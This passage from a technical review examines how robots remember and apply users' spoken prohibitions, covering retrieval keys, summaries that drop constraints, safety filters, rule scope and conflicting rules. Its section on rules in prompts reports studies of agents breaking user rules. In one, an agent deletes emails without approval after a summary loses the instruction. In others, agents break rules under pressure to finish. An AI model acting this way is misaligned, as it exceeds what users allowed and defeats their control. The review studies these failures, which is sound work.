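| Hold the pot by its base | carry, plant pot | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Lift the pot slowly | lift, plant pot | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Turn the vase to face the window | place, vase | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Not over the laptop | carry, cup | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 |

If the system fetches three entries, the model receives the one about which way to turn a vase but not the laptop rule. Weighting the action three times as heavily as the object would raise the laptop rule's score to 0.83 and lower the vase entry's to 0.65. But it would also raise the score of every other entry about carrying, and a large memory could contain dozens.

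The underlying problem is that the word "laptop" appears in neither the key nor the query, because both describe what the robot is handling and the task doesn't involve handling the laptop. This kind of key works well for tips, which are usually about the object in the gripper, but badly for prohibitions, many of which are about objects the robot should leave alone. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues for a richer record that links a situation and an action to their consequence. An entry filed under "liquid could drip on electronics" would match the plant pot much better.

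*Knowing the Store* (2026) describes a similar failure in text-based agents. A user plans a Saturday hike and then cancels it. The agent retrieves the plan but not the cancellation, because it "never asks for the record that would have stopped it".

If a robot arm does not retain the tip to hold a cup by its handle, it usually fumbles the cup and the user repeats the advice. If it does not retain the rule against carrying coffee over a laptop, it can still deliver the coffee, and the task counts as a success. In MEMO, a step that nobody interrupts can even become a code template, so carrying coffee over the laptop while nobody is watching might become a model for later deliveries.

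A retrieval success rate that is good enough for tips can therefore be too low for prohibitions. Suppose retrieval finds the right entry 95 per cent of the time and the arm carries ten drinks a day past the laptop. If the arm takes the direct path whenever it lacks the rule, it will cross the laptop about every other day. Real misses would probably be less evenly spread, because the same query tends to return the same entries. The robot could follow the rule with every cup of coffee and break it every time it moves the plant.

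MEMO's shared key would prevent this if the language model stored the laptop rule under it. The model has to choose the key when it stores the correction, based on little more than one remark about one cup.

### What gets lost in rewording

Retrieval can also return a reworded entry that is on the right subject but lacks the condition that matters. *MemFail* (2026), a test of memory systems for language models, gives the example of a woman who writes to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The memory contained that condition, but the system retrieved an entry stating that she writes "only during certain visits to places", so the model could not tell whether she would write from a beach resort. Similarly, a search could return "be careful around the laptop" but not the entry that limits the rule to liquid.

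A system can also lose a rule before retrieval begins, and prohibitions seem especially likely to disappear when a language model summarizes. The evidence comes from software agents, which shorten long conversations by replacing the earlier part with a summary (compaction). *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 constraints that users set in 44 real coding sessions. The summaries kept about 81 per cent of them, but dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

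*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested an agent that had to review an inbox and suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 per cent of sessions.

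MEMO's clustering also uses a language model to summarize, although it condenses a few related remarks instead of a long conversation. Christie and colleagues do not report whether this step drops prohibitions more often than other advice. A cautious design would keep the user's exact words next to the rephrased rule and exempt prohibitions from condensing.

### Rules in a prompt and rules in a controller

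Even if the right sentence reaches the language model, the model may not act on it. In *A Pragmatist Robot* (2025), a physical robot had to put a tennis ball in a box, but a mug was in the way. The robot retrieved a relevant memory about clearing an obstruction first. Its vision-language model sometimes judged that the mug hardly mattered and ignored the memory, and the robot failed the task.

Tests on software agents give different results on how often this happens. In *Governance Decay* (2026), no model broke a rule that was still in its full context, but a single compaction step raised the violation rate to 30 per cent. This suggests that written rules work well as long as they stay in context. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), however, 12 open models broke more rules when strongly pushed to finish their tasks. They broke rules placed in their surroundings more often than the same rules stated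 by the user, and in most of those cases the agent had first read the rule and written it down.

The difference may lie in the pressure to finish the task and in where the rule comes from. Both could matter for a robot with a memory, because it has a task to complete and reads the user's rule from a file instead of hearing it from the user. A stored rule also has no effect unless the policy that moves the arm follows it, and the results of Tabbara and colleagues suggest that a VLA may not.

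A rule in a safety filter does not depend on the model's cooperation.

| | Rule as text in a prompt | Rule in a safety filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When it has an effect | When the system loads or retrieves it and the model follows it | At every control step |
| What it can cover | Anything a person can say | Conditions the robot can measure |
| If the planner ignores it | The arm carries out the bad plan | The filter replaces the action |
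| How a user changes it | By editing a sentence | By changing the failure set |

Code lies between the two. In ARCHITECT, a participant said that the arm should keep lowering the pasta box until it touched the shelf. The resulting skill includes the sentence "Never ungrasp before contact" and a sample program that lowers the gripper by up to 25 centimetres, stopping when it detects a force of about 5 newtons. A program with this lowering command checks for contact before it lets go, but the language model can still omit the command from the next program.

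*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes a robot agent that began checking the area its base would sweep in every movement after a turn swung the back of the base into a cabinet. The agent also kept an operator's correction to stand up before lifting a bucket, because lifting from a squat had overloaded its wrist.

CarryOn has both a memory for prohibitions and a safety filter, but they are not connected. The filter predicts where the gripper and any object it holds will be over the next five actions. It allows only the actions before the first predicted position within about 7 centimetres of an obstacle. In 900 simulated episodes with a VLA that had already trained on safe demonstrations, the filter cut the share of episodes with a violation from 52.6 to 6.1 per cent. The share that succeeded without a violation stayed at about 25 per cent.

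The filter identifies obstacles from the camera image and exempts objects the robot must touch for the current task. It does not use the entries under "profile:avoid". It would probably stop a cup from hitting the laptop, but the cup could still pass half a metre above the keyboard, even if the user had repeatedly objected.

Some designers deliberately separate memory from control. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) presents PHILIA, a system that does not let stored text directly influence low-level control and leaves real-time safety checks to software on the robot. This protects the motors from a mistaken or malicious memory, but a spoken prohibition can then affect the robot only through the planner, unless someone builds a checked route from the memory to the safety filter.

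This approach could translate each stored prohibition into part of the failure set, as Santos and colleagues did for commands within a single drive. The robot would then look for laptops whenever its cameras were on, whatever it was carrying, so it would not need to match "cup" with "plant pot" to find the rule. It would still need to recognize the laptop and determine whether the object in its gripper could spill.

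### How often robots break the rules they remember

DROC's tests count corrections, and MEMO's and ARCHITECT's also measure task success and progress. None of them reports how often the robot broke a stored prohibition, so an arm could score full marks for delivering coffee even if it carried the cup over the laptop after being told not to.

CarryOn's tests come somewhat closer. After a user stated a dietary preference and the researchers restarted the program, the robot chose all 24 sandwich steps correctly. In a packing task for two users with different habits, the robot made 16 of 18 choices correctly, with forbidden items counted as errors. In a single demonstration, the robot lifted a lid for a vegetarian user, found meat where it expected a carrot, and declined to serve it. But the scores combine forbidden choices with other mistakes, such as leaving out a step.

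The closest test is LUDIUS, in which Kim and colleagues simulate a week in each of several households. Residents mention things, such as allergies, religious diets and injuries, that the robot should act on days later. When a resident with a garlic allergy asks for the ingredients of a garlic pasta, the robot fails the episode if it brings garlic. Six models, each the best from its developer, passed an average of 87.4 per cent of the memory episodes.

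That average also covers favourite drinks, daily routines and who owns which cup, and the paper gives no separate figure for constraints. A failure rate of about one in eight might be acceptable for drinks but not for allergies. In a separate set of safety episodes, the models also made some dangerous choices, such as serving alcohol to someone whose medication restricted it. Kim and colleagues attribute these choices to a failure to apply common safety knowledge, which a better memory would not fix.

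The simulator leaves out motor control, so LUDIUS tests which object the robot brings and to whom, but not the path its arm takes. It therefore cannot test a rule like "not over the laptop".

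## How far a correction generalizes

Even if the robot has stored and retrieved the laptop rule correctly, it still has to decide whether the rule applies to what is on the desk today. The scene can differ in four ways from the one in which the user spoke:

- The same object is in a new position, for example because the laptop has moved to the other end of the desk.
- The object is new, such as a phone lying where the laptop was.
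- The task is new, and the arm is watering a plant instead of bringing coffee.
- The user is new, because a colleague has sat down at the desk.

A correction can be hard to generalize even when the only change is an object's position. *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that sets a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table. The person says, "Not there." They could be objecting to how close the glass is to the laptop or to the edge. Once the laptop has been moved to the middle of the table, the original spot is fine if the problem was the laptop, but still wrong if it was the edge.

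### One rule, four test cases

We can tell which scope a robot has learned by testing it on cases where the possible scopes predict different behavior. In this illustrative table, the toy laptop is solid plastic, and the empty cup passes over the real laptop.

| Scope of the rule | Coffee over a phone | Coffee over a toy laptop | Empty cup over the laptop | Coffee over a sleeping cat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
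| This laptop | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Anything called a laptop | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| All electronics | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Liquids over things that water damages | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Liquids over anything a spill could harm | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

Most people would probably want the last row, but all five rules fit the corrected motion.

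The right answer for the empty cup depends on the user's reason. Someone who worries about a cup falling on the screen would want the robot to keep the empty cup away too, so neither rule about liquids would be right. The toy laptop also tests the robot's vision, because even with the right rule, the robot will take a needless detour if it mistakes the toy for a real laptop.

### Too narrow or too wide

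If the rule is too narrow, the arm carries coffee over the phone, and if it is too wide, the arm takes detours that nobody asked for. Suppose the arm spills once in 500 crossings and a phone costs 500 euros. Each crossing over the phone then costs one euro on average, while a detour of a few seconds costs perhaps 2 cents. On these figures, the detour is worth taking if the chance that coffee would ruin the object exceeds 2 per cent.

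If clutter blocks every other path, a rule that is too wide stops the robot from delivering the coffee at all. If the coffee is worth 50 cents to the user, the robot should give up only when the chance of ruining something is above 50 per cent. Applying a correction broadly therefore does little harm on an open desk, where the robot can take a detour, but much more on a crowded one.

Users notice a rule that is too wide sooner than one that is too narrow, as they do with forbidden regions on a floor. A rule that is too narrow causes no visible problem until something it should have covered, such as a phone, lies in the arm's path.

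There is little experimental evidence on this trade-off. Zhang and colleagues tested scope with unequal harms once, but the study failed its own validity check, and they make no claim about safety. Their main score penalizes a wrong action only as much as it rewards an acceptable one, which is far too lenient for a robot carrying coffee over a laptop.

### When the objects move

Kotapati, Gao and Lin (2026), in *Pack It My Way*, tested how a robot applies a spoken correction after the surrounding objects move. Twelve people watched a physical robot arm place an object in a container that already held two others, then corrected the placement with one spoken instruction. The researchers rearranged the other two objects, and the arm had to place its object again without further help.

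The system stored each correction as a reference object, a direction and a distance. For some preferences, this still worked after the objects were rearranged. In one task, participants had to place a soft object so that it protected a fragile object from a heavy one, and placement quality did not fall significantly. When the aim was to pack objects tightly or loosely, placement quality rose because the stored relation happened to suit the new layout better.

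It worked less well when the object had to go with a related one, as in "group it with Object 2". The score for this task was

score = 1 − distance to the related object ÷ (distance to the related object + distance to the unrelated object).

As an illustration, suppose the system stores "10 cm to the right of Object 2" while an unrelated object is 20 cm to the left of Object 2. The new object is then 30 cm from the unrelated one, and the score is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. If the unrelated object moves to 15 cm to the right of Object 2, the stored relation puts the new object only 5 cm from the unrelated one, and the score falls to 1 − 10/15 = 0.33. The new object is still the specified distance from Object 2, but the placement no longer serves the purpose of the correction. In the study, the grouping score fell significantly after spoken corrections, but not after corrections in which a human expert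 steered the arm.

The result for protection is encouraging, but the study had twelve participants, so the lack of a significant decline is weak evidence that nothing got worse. The objects had the same shape and carried printed markers, and participants had a card with the accepted phrases, so the study tested the stored relation more than the robot's speech recognition or vision. It also tested where an object ends up, not the path it takes.

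If the system stores the correction to the arm carrying coffee as "not above the laptop", the rule remains correct wherever the laptop goes. Storing it as "pass 20 cm to the left of the laptop" would produce the same motion now, but could take the cup over a phone later placed there.

### Adding features and widening them

Knowing a new object's position is not enough if the robot has no feature for that object. ALGAE (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose a feature that the robot seems to lack, relearns the weights from demonstrations, and repeats. A correction about a laptop can give the robot a laptop feature, but it will need another correction to get one for phones. The list of features also keeps growing, so a feature that mattered once can continue to affect the arm's path.

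FLEX can also widen and remove features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes three operations that it runs in a fixed order after each correction, using GPT-4o:

1. ADD gives the model the scene, the task, the current features and all corrections so far. The prompt asks whether the current features already explain the new correction. If they don't, the model proposes exactly one new feature, such as the distance to the laptop, and a second prompt asks for code to calculate it.
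2. GENERALIZE first asks for the purpose of the correction in no more than two sentences. It then asks, for each feature, whether this purpose concerns it. If so, the model renames the feature after a property that the objects share, so "laptop" might become "electronic". It also rewrites the code to cover every object with that property.
3. MASK asks about one feature at a time. The model answers 1 if the robot needs the feature to judge its motions and 0 if it does not, and FLEX removes every feature that gets a 0.

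ADD comes first so that FLEX can widen a new feature immediately. MASK comes last so that it evaluates features in their final form, though it can remove a feature the user still needs.

GENERALIZE depends on property lists that someone has to supply. In the coffee scene, the lists for the laptop and the phone both include "metal" and "electronic". The model is allowed to use only listed properties, and only one for each feature. If it picked "metal" instead of "electronic", the arm would also avoid a metal spoon.

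FLEX would therefore do well on only part of the scope test above. It can extend the laptop rule to the phone, and it will ignore the toy laptop if nobody has listed it as electronic. It can cover the cat only if the lists include a property the cat shares with the laptop, such as "harmed by hot liquid". It would probably make an unnecessary detour with the empty cup, because the ADD prompt specifies a feature based on the robot's position relative to objects, which leaves out the cup's contents.

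Widening a feature can also weaken protection for the original object. The sample code in the prompts averages the penalties for coming close to each matching object. Suppose a path over the laptop has a penalty of 10 when the laptop is the only match. If FLEX widens the feature to all electronics and the desk holds four other devices, all well away from the arm, the penalty for the same path drops to 2. If the weight stays the same, the arm may go back to crossing the laptop. The code also ignores height, so it doesn't distinguish passing over the laptop from passing next to it.

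### How well FLEX widens a rule

The first tests took place on a simulated grid of 9 by 9 squares. In a kitchen version, the robot had to keep away from a stove and a kettle, while a fridge was harmless. In another version, it had to avoid lava and a swamp but not a meadow. Each case started with a faulty list of features and one correction, such as "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The score is the normalized reward:

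(reward of the robot's path − worst possible reward) ÷ (best possible reward − worst possible reward).

The researchers compared FLEX with ALGAE and two other methods. One started with a long list of features and only removed features from it. The other asked the language model to write the whole new list at once.

| What the list needed | ALGAE (adds only) | Removes only | Whole list at once | FLEX |
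| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Widening | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Removing | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Adding and widening | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Adding and removing | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Removing and widening | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

FLEX did best or tied for best in every row, and the other methods did much worse on cases that needed only widening. However, the researchers built each case to need particular edits and wrote the property lists themselves. Each result also comes from only five random layouts.

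In a separate check with 105 trials for each operation, ADD made the wrong edit in 8.6 per cent of trials, GENERALIZE in 5.7 per cent and MASK in 3.8 per cent. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would lead to at least one wrong edit. Some wrong edits may be harmless in a given scene but could matter when the scene changes.

The average score of 0.91 also doesn't show whether the robot ever entered a square it should have avoided. Ten runs that each score 0.91 have the same average as nine perfect runs and one that scores 0.1. The two outcomes may be equally good if the correction expresses a preference about style, but if it is meant to stop the robot from carrying coffee over a laptop, the second could mean one ruined keyboard in ten deliveries. For a constraint like that, a count of violations would be more useful than an average.

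The next tests used a simulated arm and a series of five corrections, with the objects changing between stages. The arm carried one of three things:

| The arm carries | It should avoid | Harmless object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A full cup of coffee | Laptop, phone | Wooden bowl |
| A lit candle | Box of tissues, paper towels | Fork |
| A bowling ball | Wineglass, ceramic plate | Napkin |

The coffee series begins with the simulated user mistakenly saying "Go near the bowl". A laptop then appears, and the user objects to spills on it. When the bowl and laptop later overlap, the arm is drawn to the bowl and repelled by the laptop until the user says "Wait, ignore the bowl now". The last two stages use the phone to show whether a learned rule is too narrow. FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept scoring well on earlier and later stages. The other methods got worse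 as corrections accumulated.

Twelve people then corrected FLEX, ALGAE and the method that only removes features. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both for understanding their intent. They also rated it higher than ALGAE for doing the task as they wanted and for not changing things that were already right. It wasn't significantly easier to use than either.

Before typing each correction, participants saw the goal motion next to the robot's current motion, and the researchers had already chosen the preference the correction should express. At home, users see only the wrong motion, and they may not have decided whether their rule includes phones. When the researchers combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a physical arm, FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of the series. This shows that FLEX can learn from ordinary wording, but not that people would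 teach it the right scope unaided.

### Matching new objects to known ones

GIFT, the system by Amin and colleagues, deals with new objects without changing the robot's features or weights. It starts from demonstrations instead of spoken corrections and uses GPT-4o in three steps:

1. The model compares a person's demonstrations with default motions, such as the shortest path, and suggests three possible motives, starting with the most likely.
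2. It groups the known objects under a short question that fits the motives, such as "is this a fruit?"
3. It matches each new object to a known one or labels it a "distractor", which the reward ignores.

If GIFT matches a phone to the laptop, the robot treats the phone the way it learned to treat the laptop. GIFT repeats the matching ten times and keeps the most common answer. A spoken correction that includes a reason, such as "it might spill", could probably replace much of the first step.

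Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks: keeping a mug of liquid away from things that water damages, sweeping paper away from a spill, packing a backpack with art supplies or reading material, and storing valuables or electronics in a drawer. According to the paper's abstract, the tests used more than 50 unseen objects, but in the task description that number covers the training and test objects together.

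The main measure was the win rate, the share of motion pairs in which the reward picked the motion the person preferred. GIFT had the highest win rate on every task, leading the next-best method by 7 per cent on the mug and spill tasks and by 20 per cent on the backpack and drawer tasks.

The errors of the other methods show why the purpose matters. Methods that compared pictures or names tended to group a toothbrush or a broomstick with a paintbrush, and modelling clay with irrelevant objects. They also rated a paper ring as similar to a diamond ring and an iPad as dissimilar, although the aim was to store valuables. Using the correct answers to choose their thresholds didn't fix this. A language model that matched objects without an inferred purpose missed many relevant ones. GIFT matched fewer irrelevant objects and missed fewer relevant ones than these methods.

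For the laptop rule, matching a toy to the laptop makes the robot take a detour, whereas labelling a phone a distractor makes it carry coffee over the phone. A win rate doesn't distinguish between these two errors. The mug task, which is closest to the laptop rule, was one of the two tasks with the smaller lead, and the tests on a physical arm covered only the backpack and the drawer.

GIFT's prompts also favour broad rules by instructing the model to describe categories instead of objects, for example "sharp objects near fruit" instead of scalpels near peaches. A user who means one particular laptop is therefore likely to get a rule about a whole category. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the model's choice of category can vary unpredictably and that GIFT doesn't abstain when it is uncertain. It has to classify the sleeping cat as either a kind of laptop or a distractor, even if both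 answers seem doubtful.

GIFT also proves that the error in the reward stays small as long as new objects are similar enough to the ones they are matched with. But the proof relies on a similarity score that the language model sets to either 0 or 1, so if the model wrongly gives a toothbrush a 1, the calculated error is zero.

### New tasks and new users

Neither FLEX nor GIFT shows that a rule learned in one task works in another. GIFT learned each task separately, and each series in the FLEX tests kept the same object in the gripper. The evidence for transfer is better for systems that store corrections as text and code, but their tests didn't measure how often the robot broke a prohibition.

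There is even less evidence about new users. Both systems depend on a language model's assumptions about what people usually want. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* notes that these assumptions fail for personal or counterintuitive preferences. The robot can reasonably keep coffee away from a colleague's laptop too, since the colleague would probably want that, but it should not put their cup to the left of the keyboard just because the previous user is left-handed.

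To make this distinction, the robot has to remember whose rule it is. *EgoAsk* (2026) presents a household assistant whose language model records the person, the object and any qualifiers or conditions in what a user says, such as that a particular user drinks only water from a particular cup. The prompt also lets a speaker describe someone else's preference. The assistant asks for clarification if the scope is unclear or the statement conflicts with memory.

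### Asking the user about scope

By asking a question, a robot can learn in seconds what it would otherwise have to infer from several corrections. If the five scopes in the table above were the only candidates, two or three yes-or-no questions would identify the right one. The robot could start with "May I carry coffee over your phone?" If the user says no, it could ask about an empty cup over the laptop and then, if that is fine, about the cat. If the user says yes, it only needs to ask about the toy laptop.

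But few people want to answer a series of questions right after stopping a robot from spilling coffee. The single question "Is that because it might spill?" would rule out three of the five scopes and is easy to answer. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) point out in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* that a question can separate the options efficiently but be hard to answer, which can lead to wrong or uncertain replies that then require more questions.

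A robot can also respond to one mistake by asking about a wider class of cases. *ADAPT* (2025) includes a prompt with the example of a robot that didn't know its user wanted almonds on chia pudding. The suggested question is about toppings for "sweet breakfasts, like chia pudding", so the answer also applies to other sweet breakfasts. Similarly, a robot corrected for carrying a drink near a laptop could ask, "Should I keep drinks away from all electronics, like your laptop?"

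The robot can also ask for a demonstration. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot works out which features the earlier demonstrations left uncertain and names them when it asks for more. In simulation, this recovered the intended reward better than random requests. With a physical arm, people gave more informative demonstrations when the robot named the uncertain features than when they got no guidance or were first shown what the robot had learned.

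Zhang and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of asking questions, but only in simulation. Their robot had to choose objects or places according to a rule it had not been told, and it learned from yes-or-no feedback. If it had feedback on the same action in a nearly identical scene, it followed that feedback. Otherwise, it combined three predictions: one from similar past cases, one from about 1,800 possible rules, and one from a simple statistical model. It gave more weight to predictions that had matched earlier feedback.

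One version could ask up to three questions when it estimated a 25 to 75 per cent chance that its best action was acceptable. Each answer listed all the acceptable actions in the current scene. An acceptable action earned one point, a wrong action lost one point, and each question lost half a point.

| | New scenes, no questions | New scenes, with questions | Repeated scenes, no questions | Repeated scenes, with questions |
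| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptable actions in 36 jobs | 24.7 | 25.8 | 25.9 | 27.1 |
| Wrong actions per 100 jobs | 12.4 | 11.1 | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| Questions in 36 jobs | 0 | 1.65 | 0 | 1.31 |
| Average score per job | 0.564 | 0.583 | 0.650 | 0.681 |

In new scenes, the robot asked about 3.5 questions for each wrong action it avoided, compared with about two in repeated scenes. Asking questions also let it find acceptable actions for some jobs it would otherwise have declined. The gain is modest, especially since the simulated user never gave a wrong answer and always listed every acceptable action, which most people wouldn't do.

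The researchers also tried choosing questions to settle a rule's scope, but this worked no better than asking whenever the robot was unsure. Giving a simpler version of the learner exact facts about each new scene, instead of what it inferred from the camera, raised its score by 0.131, about seven times the gain from questions shown in the table. Some apparent errors of scope may therefore be errors in identifying or locating objects.

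A smaller test with a simulated robot that pushed objects compared Zhang and colleagues' method with an agent built on GPT-6.1 Sol that kept its own examples and written rules. Out of 120 jobs, the method completed 96 acceptably and the agent 94. The method asked 6 optional questions and completed 12 wrong actions, while the agent asked 11 questions and completed 8.

The method scores 81 and the agent 80.5 when each question loses half a point and each wrong action loses one. If each wrong action lost ten points instead, the method would score −27 and the agent 8.5 (illustrative figures). Carrying coffee over a laptop is closer to the second case, so a robot learning this kind of rule should probably ask more questions than a scoring system with equal penalties would favour.

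## Contradictory and outdated rules

Even if a robot gets the scope of every correction right, it can end up with rules it cannot follow together. Suppose a robot 0.5 m wide makes deliveries to a kitchen along a corridor 1.2 m wide. Someone tells it to stay off the rug, which covers 0.5 m along one wall. Weeks later, someone tells it to keep away from the plants along the other wall, and the robot stores a margin of 0.4 m. Each rule alone leaves enough room, 0.7 m beside the rug or 0.8 m beside the plants. Together they leave 0.3 m, so the robot can no longer get through.

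The conflict comes from the widths of the corridor and the robot, not from a contradiction between the two sentences. In a corridor 1.5 m wide, the same rules would leave 0.6 m and cause no trouble.

### Four kinds of conflict

| Kind of conflict | Example | What would resolve it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two users disagree | One wants cups to the left of the keyboard, the other to the right | A separate rule for each, or a decision about whose rule counts |
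| One user changes their mind | "Stay off the rug" in May, "you can use the rug now" in June | Deleting the old rule |
| Two sensible rules cannot both be met | The rug and the plants | Deciding which rule gives way, and only in that corridor |
| The reason for a rule has gone | The rug was wet and has dried | Noticing the change, which nobody may mention |

A robot can easily confuse a disagreement between two people with one person's change of mind. If its memory contains one rule for the rug and one against it, and neither records who gave it, the robot cannot tell which has happened. Deleting the older rule is right if one person changed their mind, but if two people disagree, it removes a rule that one of them still wants. MEMO, which keeps corrections in a shared skillbook, labels each remark with the action, the objects and the scene. Christie and colleagues pooled remarks from 20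 people and do not describe a label for the speaker. The speaker's identity would matter for house rules, though it hardly matters for tips on opening a toaster.

A rule whose reason no longer applies is harder to detect than a contradiction because there is no second remark to compare it with. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* gives two possible reasons for keeping a robot off an exercise mat: someone is working out there, or the owner wants the mat to stay clean. "Avoid the floor mat" fits both reasons, but only the first ends with the workout. Unless the robot stored the reason along with the region, it can't know to check whether anyone is still exercising.

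### How stored rules disappear

The wheeled robot of Santos and colleagues only adds forbidden areas to its map, so a user cannot withdraw one. Saying "you can use the rug now" might even have the opposite effect, because the object detector receives all commands so far as one text and would get another mention of the rug to search for. The experiments included no such command. Keeping every region is reasonable for a single drive, but over months in a home the regions would accumulate until they blocked a corridor.

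FLEX edits the robot's list of features after each correction and can drop a rule when a user says "Wait, ignore the bowl now". *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* gives a formula in which the MASK step keeps a feature only if it is relevant to the latest correction. Taken literally, this would delete a rule about the laptop as soon as someone said "don't swing the cup so much".

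The published prompt is safer than the formula because it also includes the task and all earlier corrections. FLEX's high scores after the remark about the bowl suggest that it kept the laptop feature. But the language model is prompted for a "minimal set" of features, and the prompt's worked example keeps only those about the object named in the instruction. An instruction to move a coffee cup doesn't mention a laptop, so keeping an old laptop rule depends on the model giving enough weight to a growing list of past remarks. The prompt also describes the current scene, so the model might drop the rule when the laptop is elsewhere.

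If every correction had MASK's error rate of 3.8 per cent and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong edit in 20 corrections would be about 54 per cent. The paper doesn't report how many of the errors removed a feature that should have stayed.

Some methods, such as that of Xie and colleagues, learn a limit by eliminating weights, so if the user later wants the opposite, the right weights may be gone. Xie and colleagues' method warns when no weights remain, which would at least alert the user that something has changed.

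### Why success is no evidence against a prohibition

MEMO drops remarks that contradict code that has already worked, because Christie and colleagues reason that good advice should be consistent with such code. This is sensible for advice on how to do a task, but it fails for prohibitions, because code that successfully gets the coffee delivered can still make the robot carry it over the laptop.

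The difference shows up in how likely the code is to succeed when it ignores a remark. These figures are illustrative:

| Stored remark | Success rate if the remark is right | Success rate if the remark is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Pull the handle harder" | 10% | 90% |
| "Not over the laptop" | 95% | 95% |

By Bayes' rule, one success makes the advice about the handle nine times less credible relative to the alternative. The laptop rule stays equally credible however often the code works, so dropping it on this evidence would be a mistake.

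In MEMO's study, people judged whether each step had succeeded, which gives some protection. Someone who cared about the laptop could have stopped the arm or called the step a failure. But this works only if the person watching knows the rule, and the person judging a task was often not the one who had corrected it earlier, because each new participant continued where the previous one had stopped. It also works only if the laptop is there. Code that worked on an empty desk may carry the cup in a straight line, and a later rule against that path could then look like bad advice.

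These dangers in FLEX and MEMO are inferences from the published designs. Neither paper reports a robot that lost a prohibition in this way. One precaution would be to treat success as evidence only against advice, and to remove a prohibition only when a person says to.

A person's approval is better evidence than a finished task. *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (2023) describes an agent that learns constraints from a teacher's corrections and from the teacher's "yes". In one experiment the teacher always states the full rule, and in another the teacher states half the rules only partially. The teacher corrects every wrong action, so a missing correction is evidence that the action was right. It is weaker evidence at home, where the user was often in another room and did not see the action.

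### Letting the latest rule win

The simplest remedy is to replace an old rule when a new one contradicts it. The robot looks for stored rules about the same object and action, compares their dates, and deletes the older one. This handles a change of mind well if the same person gave both rules and meant the second one to last. But "Go over the rug, the door is blocked" is probably an exception for one trip, and the robot would wrongly delete the rule against crossing the rug.

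If two users disagree, the same procedure lets whoever spoke last decide, and they may keep correcting the robot in turn. The procedure would change nothing in the corridor, because one rule concerns the rug and the other the plants, so the robot would find no older rule to replace. When the reason for a rule no longer applies, users usually don't make a later remark that would trigger a replacement.

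Marking the old rule as inactive, with its speaker and date, would be safer than deleting it. A user who objected again could then restore the original wording instead of teaching the rule from the beginning.

### Ranking rules by speaker or severity

A robot can also rank its rules and, when two conflict, follow the higher one regardless of date. Ranking by speaker is easy to implement if the robot recognizes voices, but it can let an office manager's preference for serving almond biscuits override a visitor's nut allergy. Ranking by severity avoids this by putting rules that prevent injury first, then rules that prevent damage, then preferences.

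*Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) gives each rule a priority and a weight. The agent trades off rules of the same priority by weight, but no amount of obedience to lower-priority rules justifies breaking a higher-priority one. In the paper's example, a robot in a shop must not leave with anything it has not bought, and it must leave holding everything. The first rule has the higher priority, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves the watch behind. If the two rules had the same priority, enough desirable goods could justify shoplifting.

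The survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) defines a prioritized safety specification in much the same way, with levels of priority and a weight for each rule. The hard part for a household robot is assigning rules to levels. "Not over the laptop" and "stay off the rug" sound equally firm, and neither includes a priority. A language model could assign one based on the likely harm, but the rug's priority would be a guess because the rug might be worthless or an heirloom.

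Weights alone are also hard to set. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) review work on motion planning in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* and report that suitable weights depend heavily on the situation and that people easily misinterpret them. Halder and colleagues prefer a strict order of rules, but also discuss rulebooks, which can leave some rules unranked relative to each other. Leaving rules unranked suits two users who have not agreed whose rule matters more, but the planner may then find several solutions and have no basis for choosing among them.

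### Checking a new rule before accepting it

It would be better to discover the conflict in the corridor when the second rule arrives than when the robot is stuck. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, use a definition that a robot could check:

A and B conflict if A is required, B is required, and A and B are not possible together.

They also explain why a robot that reasons by logic cannot simply store both rules. In standard logics of obligation, a single conflict implies that everything is obligatory, so the robot could derive any duty.

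*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2024) describes a "safety chip" that provides much of what is needed for such a check. A language model translates each rule into linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions over time such as "always" and "eventually", and an expert confirms the translation. The system joins all the rules with "and" and converts the result into an automaton, a diagram of states that shows which sequences of actions are allowed. Before each action, a monitor checks whether the robot could still satisfy the rules afterwards. If not, the monitor blocks the action and the language model generates an explanation so that the planner can try another action.

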